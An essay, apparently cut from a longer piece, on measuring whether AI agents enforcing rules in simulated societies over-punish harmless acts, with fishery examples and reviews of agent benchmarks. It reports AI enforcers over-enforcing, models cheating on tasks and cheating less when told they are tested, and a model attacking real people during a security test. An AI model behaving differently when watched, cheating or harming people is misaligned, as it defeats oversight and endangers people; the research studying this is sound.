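| Doesn't break the wording | 20% | 3% |

The effects of text and purpose are the pulls of wording and purpose from the restaurant cases, measured here in percentage points:

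*effect of text = (96 + 70) ÷ 2 − (20 + 3) ÷ 2 = 83 − 11.5 = 71.5 points*

*effect of purpose = (96 + 20) ÷ 2 − (70 + 3) ÷ 2 = 58 − 36.5 = 21.5 points*

This enforcer responds more than three times as strongly to the rule's wording as to its purpose. An enforcer that followed the purpose perfectly would score 0 for wording and 100 for purpose.

These two numbers can hide important differences. An enforcer that fines only acts that break the wording and also harm the purpose scores 50 on both effects. So does an enforcer that fines any act that does either. The cautious one never punishes a harmless act but misses half of the harmful kinds, while the severe one misses nothing but punishes one of the two harmless kinds every time. Researchers should therefore publish all four rates and also count the two errors directly:

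*over-enforcement rate = cases punished where punishing does net harm ÷ all cases where punishing would do net harm*

*under-enforcement rate = cases left unpunished where punishing would do net good ÷ all cases where punishing would do net good*

Suppose fines are cheap enough to impose that every harmful act is worth fining. If the four kinds of case are equally common, the invented enforcer's over-enforcement rate is (70 + 3) ÷ 2 = 36.5 per cent. Its under-enforcement rate is (4 + 80) ÷ 2 = 42 per cent.

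In a real group, the four kinds of catch would not be equally common. Of 1,000 catches, for example, 850 might be ordinary, 100 might break the wording and harm the purpose, 40 might break only the wording, and 10 might harm only the purpose. The enforcer would then impose about 152 fines, about 54 of them (35 per cent) for harmless acts. Nearly half of those 54 would go to agents that had kept to the wording as well. An error rate of 3 per cent in ordinary cases can therefore lead to almost as many fines for harmless acts as a rate of 70 per cent in rare ones.

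The 20 per cent rate for acts that harm only the purpose may understate how often the enforcer recognises harm. It may see that the destructive net is harmful but think it has no authority to fine an agent that kept to the limit. The researcher can test this by adding an option to refer the case to the governor. An enforcer that chooses this option has noticed the harm and stayed within its authority.

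Error rates also treat a trivial mistake and a disastrous one alike, so the test needs a measure of the damage:

*welfare lost = group outcome under the best available policy − group outcome under the enforcer*

The best available policy is the best one the model could have carried out with its powers and information. For example, an enforcer that can't change the catch limit is responsible for the fines it issues, but not for the fish that other agents leave in the lake because they obey the limit.

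### When the reason for the rule disappears

The second half of the test takes place in a running society, because single decisions can't show whether an enforcer notices that a rule is no longer useful. The following example is also invented, but its lake works like Rehm's. The fish left after each round double, up to the lake's capacity. Each of the five agents needs 7 fish a round and has no savings.

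A drought has cut the lake's capacity from 100 fish to 75. If every agent caught 10 fish, 25 would remain and grow to 50, and the next round's catch would empty the lake. The group therefore limits each agent to 7. The total catch is 35, and the remaining 40 fish are enough to refill the lake. When the drought ends, the capacity returns to 100. The table compares the catch under the old limit with the best catch, which feeds everyone and fills the lake as quickly as possible.

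| Round after the drought | Fish at the start | Catch under the limit | Best catch | Fish forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| 4 and later | 100 | 35 | 50 | 15 per round |

The limit remains useful for two rounds after the drought, because each fish left in the water during those rounds becomes two fish in the next round. If the group keeps the limit through round 8, it gives up 5 + (5 × 15) = 80 fish, enough to feed one agent for 11 rounds.

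Fines add to this loss. Suppose one agent catches 10 fish in round 4 while the others catch 7. The lake still refills completely, so the extra 3 fish harm nobody. An enforcer that spends 1 fish to destroy those 3 leaves the group 4 fish worse off than if it had done nothing. During the drought, the same catch would have defeated the rule's purpose by shrinking the stock, but now that the shortage is over, it breaks only the rule's wording.

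The researcher then measures two delays from round 3, when the limit first does more harm than good. One is the number of rounds until the last fine, and the other is the number until the group repeals the limit. The two can differ a great deal, because agents may stop fining one another but still forgo fish by obeying the unrepealed limit.

A short delay is good only if the group doesn't act too early. If it repeals the limit as soon as the drought ends and catches 50 fish a round, the lake is empty after two rounds. Repealing the limit two rounds too soon destroys the fishery, which is much worse than the 80 fish the group loses by keeping it six rounds too long. A score based on speed alone would rank the group that starves above the one that waits too long.

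Some groups should also play through a drought that never ends. If their agents stop fining at the same time as the others, agents in both conditions are probably just enforcing the rule less over time, not responding to the lake's recovery. Researchers could also announce the end of the drought to some groups and let others discover it from the fish counts. If only the groups that are told stop fining, the agents can respond to news about a rule's purpose but aren't checking for themselves whether the rule still serves it.

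### Checking that there is a norm to enforce

A written limit plainly exists, but an unwritten one may not. If five agents all catch 7 fish, they may be enforcing a norm, or each may have worked out independently that 7 is enough. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that distinguish these possibilities by changing the group and watching what happens:

- **Regularity.** Do the agents' catches become more alike over time? If they don't, there is no pattern to explain.
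- **Social maintenance.** Does the pattern disappear when agents lose the means to reward and punish one another? If it does, their reactions were holding it in place.
- **Multiple equilibria.** Do similar groups settle on different catches, such as 6 in one and 8 in another? If every group ends up at the same number, something other than a norm is fixing it.

Competition between high-frequency trading firms fails the last test. Each firm loses money when a rival is faster, so the firms always push one another toward more speed, and no group of them settled on a slower speed. The round-trip time for a message between Chicago and New York fell from 16 milliseconds to 13 with a new cable and then to 8.5 with microwave links.

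The size of the group can change the result. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Flint and colleagues in which populations of agents had to agree on one of two words. Below a certain size, different populations could settle on different words, but above it they always chose the same one. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A result from five agents may therefore not hold for a platform with thousands.

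Social maintenance matters most for over-enforcement. If agents keep catching 7 fish when nobody can fine them, the fines may have prevented nothing. The agents may also be following a habit they formed under earlier enforcement, and Anagnou and Salge still count such a habit as a norm. Adding newcomers who have never seen a fine would help separate the two explanations. Multiple equilibria matter less, since a group can over-enforce a limit even if every similar group would have chosen the same one.

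*Behavior is Not Enough* argues that researchers should also measure agents' beliefs about what others in the group will do and what others think they ought to do. An agent might go on fining after the drought because it believes the others still want the limit, even if it no longer sees the point. Asking agents about these beliefs could explain a delay in stopping the fines, but researchers have to measure the delay from the agents' actions, because agents can talk about a norm without following it.

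### Emergencies and absent officers

Some people break a rule for a good reason that has nothing to do with the rule's own purpose. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, built agents that decide when such a reason is good enough. The agents walk around a simulated town with traffic rules. Before breaking one, an agent rates from 1 to 100 how legitimate that would be, based on three criteria:

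- Obeying the rule would cause real harm.
- The violation is no larger than it needs to be.
- No permitted action would achieve the same result.

If the rating falls below the agent's personal threshold, the prompt tells it to obey, however much it would gain by breaking the rule.

When a café caught fire, GPT-4o agents with PAVE broke the traffic rules that stood in their way at 81 per cent of decision points. They broke unrelated rules 2 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for agents without PAVE. Being late for a meeting was not a good enough reason to break the rules. After seeing others jaywalk, late agents with PAVE copied them 4 per cent of the time, and those without it 58 per cent. Removing the threshold raised the rate for agents with PAVE to 39 per cent, so much of the good behaviour came from a direct instruction to obey. The models are also old, dating from 2024.

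An enforcer could apply the same criteria to someone else's violation. Exceeding the catch limit to keep a neighbour from starving would meet all three if nobody had fish to spare. But the criteria don't cover harmless violations. In one of Nunes and colleagues' cases, an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, and a visitor wears brand-new shoes inside. Taking them off would do the visitor no harm, so the violation fails the first criterion, and an enforcer that relied on PAVE alone would punish it. The enforcer also has to check whether the violation undermines the rule's purpose.

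PAVE also usefully measures recovery. Its agents went back to obeying the traffic rules about four time steps after leaving the area of the fire. This delay corresponds to the one in the fishery, where the enforcer has to return to normal after an emergency.

In another version of the fire scenario, traffic officers at some intersections told people to hold back. The GPT-4o agents obeyed 94 per cent of the time, even when they rated crossing as legitimate. Yehia and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted agents to respect authority. But an officer who keeps people at a red light during a fire may be over-enforcing, and agents that obey such an officer still get full marks on this measure.

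The day after the fire, once the officers had left, agents broke the rules at 4 to 9 per cent of decision points, compared with 3 to 8 per cent when there had been no officers. Yehia and colleagues conclude that the officers had no lasting effect, although elsewhere in the paper they describe deterrence that persists after enforcement ends. The comparison can't settle this because the fire was also out, so agents had little reason to break any rule, whatever the officers had done. A better test would end enforcement while agents still have a reason to break the rule. In the fishery, that means taking away the power to fine while the drought continues, then seeing whether agents still keep to 7 fish.

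### Ruling out other explanations

A high rate of over-enforcement could also come from how the experiment presents the choice. Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark, which found that several small models contributed less when they could punish, includes checks for this. Some change only the presentation, for example by listing the options in a different order or giving the history as prose instead of a table. Others change the content, such as by telling agents to be selfish.

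Changes of content shifted behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes of presentation did so in 8 of 71. Presentation mattered less often, but swapping the order of two options could have a huge effect, and so could other changes of presentation. Describing each agent's personality in a table instead of a sentence cut a Phi-3 model's rate of agreement on a shared name from 90 per cent of runs to zero. A researcher testing an enforcer should list "do nothing" first in half of the runs and give the fine several names, as Teo did.

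The experiment may also be described in a model's training data. Training data also includes the general lessons that people punish free riders and that overfishing is bad, so a model can give the right answer without working it out. Bin Tareaf ran each game in four versions: the original, one with a new story and the same payoffs, one with a new story and new numbers, and one with payoffs that made the familiar result a mistake.

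In the version of the ultimatum game that paid 40 points for a rejection, a model that calculates its payoff would reject any offer below 40. People in the ordinary game often reject offers below about a third of the total, so a model that relies on memory of human play would accept some offers between 30 and 40. Most models at first never received an offer in that range, but Bin Tareaf's fixed series of offers included it. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it seems to have remembered the human limit instead of calculating its own. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. An average rejection rate would not have shown that one model used the wrong limit and the other used none.

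The same method would work for punishment. The researcher shows the enforcer a fixed series of offences that would lead to the loss of 0, 2, 4 fish and so on unless it punishes them, then repeats the series with punishment itself losing the group more fish. For example, if each punishment loses the group 4 fish in the first run and 10 in the second, the enforcer should start punishing at harms above 4 fish and then at harms above 10. An enforcer that starts at the same point both times isn't weighing the fish lost by punishing. The researcher could also reverse the usual assumption that overfishing harms the stock, by using a lake where overcrowding spreads disease and catching too few fish does the harm.

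Even careful checks can miss the effect of the order in which options are listed. When every agent saw the names in the same order, six of Bin Tareaf's models agreed on a shared name so quickly that they didn't seem to negotiate. With a separately shuffled list for each agent, the five of these models with detailed records took 75 to 129 interactions to agree, instead of 50. Bin Tareaf thought of this control only after reading the transcripts. If a whole society of agents punishes the same agent, testers should likewise check whether that agent always comes first on the list.

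Testers should give people the same cases as the models, with the same powers and costs. Comparing their answers shows whether a model is stricter than people, but not whether it is right, since people over-enforce too. The comparison should cover the whole experiment. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of 11 models came within a preset margin of people's average contribution in the first round, but none did in the last. Most of the human data came from Western university students, who may punish differently from people elsewhere.

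Finally, each society counts as one observation. Five agents over 12 rounds make 60 decisions, but the agents react to one another, so one early quarrel can affect the decisions of all five. Bin Tareaf ran most of the repeated games 30 times in their standard form and 10 times for each variation.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the two apart. The models read 746 records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use, and answered questions about where each came from. Given one record of each kind, they would rank the test record as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers recommend publishing such scores alongside safety test results.

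A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not one suspects a test. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a choice it made. According to cheema, the company said little about whether those choices became better or worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

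A simple experiment can measure how a model's behaviour changes when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The post calls its findings very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from when it suspects this on its own.

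The researcher could easily add the same line to the enforcer's cases, but it is hard to predict whether it would raise or lower the over-enforcement rate. A model that thinks someone is testing its obedience might fine every breach, while one that thinks someone is testing its judgement might excuse the harmless ones. If the rate differs with and without the line, neither rate is a safe estimate for real use. The researcher would then need cases that look like ordinary work, such as real moderation logs with a few details changed.

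An AI enforcer's bad behaviour in a test should count even if the enforcer suspects it is being tested. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real. So an enforcer that fines a harmless agent should count as having over-enforced, even if it explains that the lake is only a simulation.
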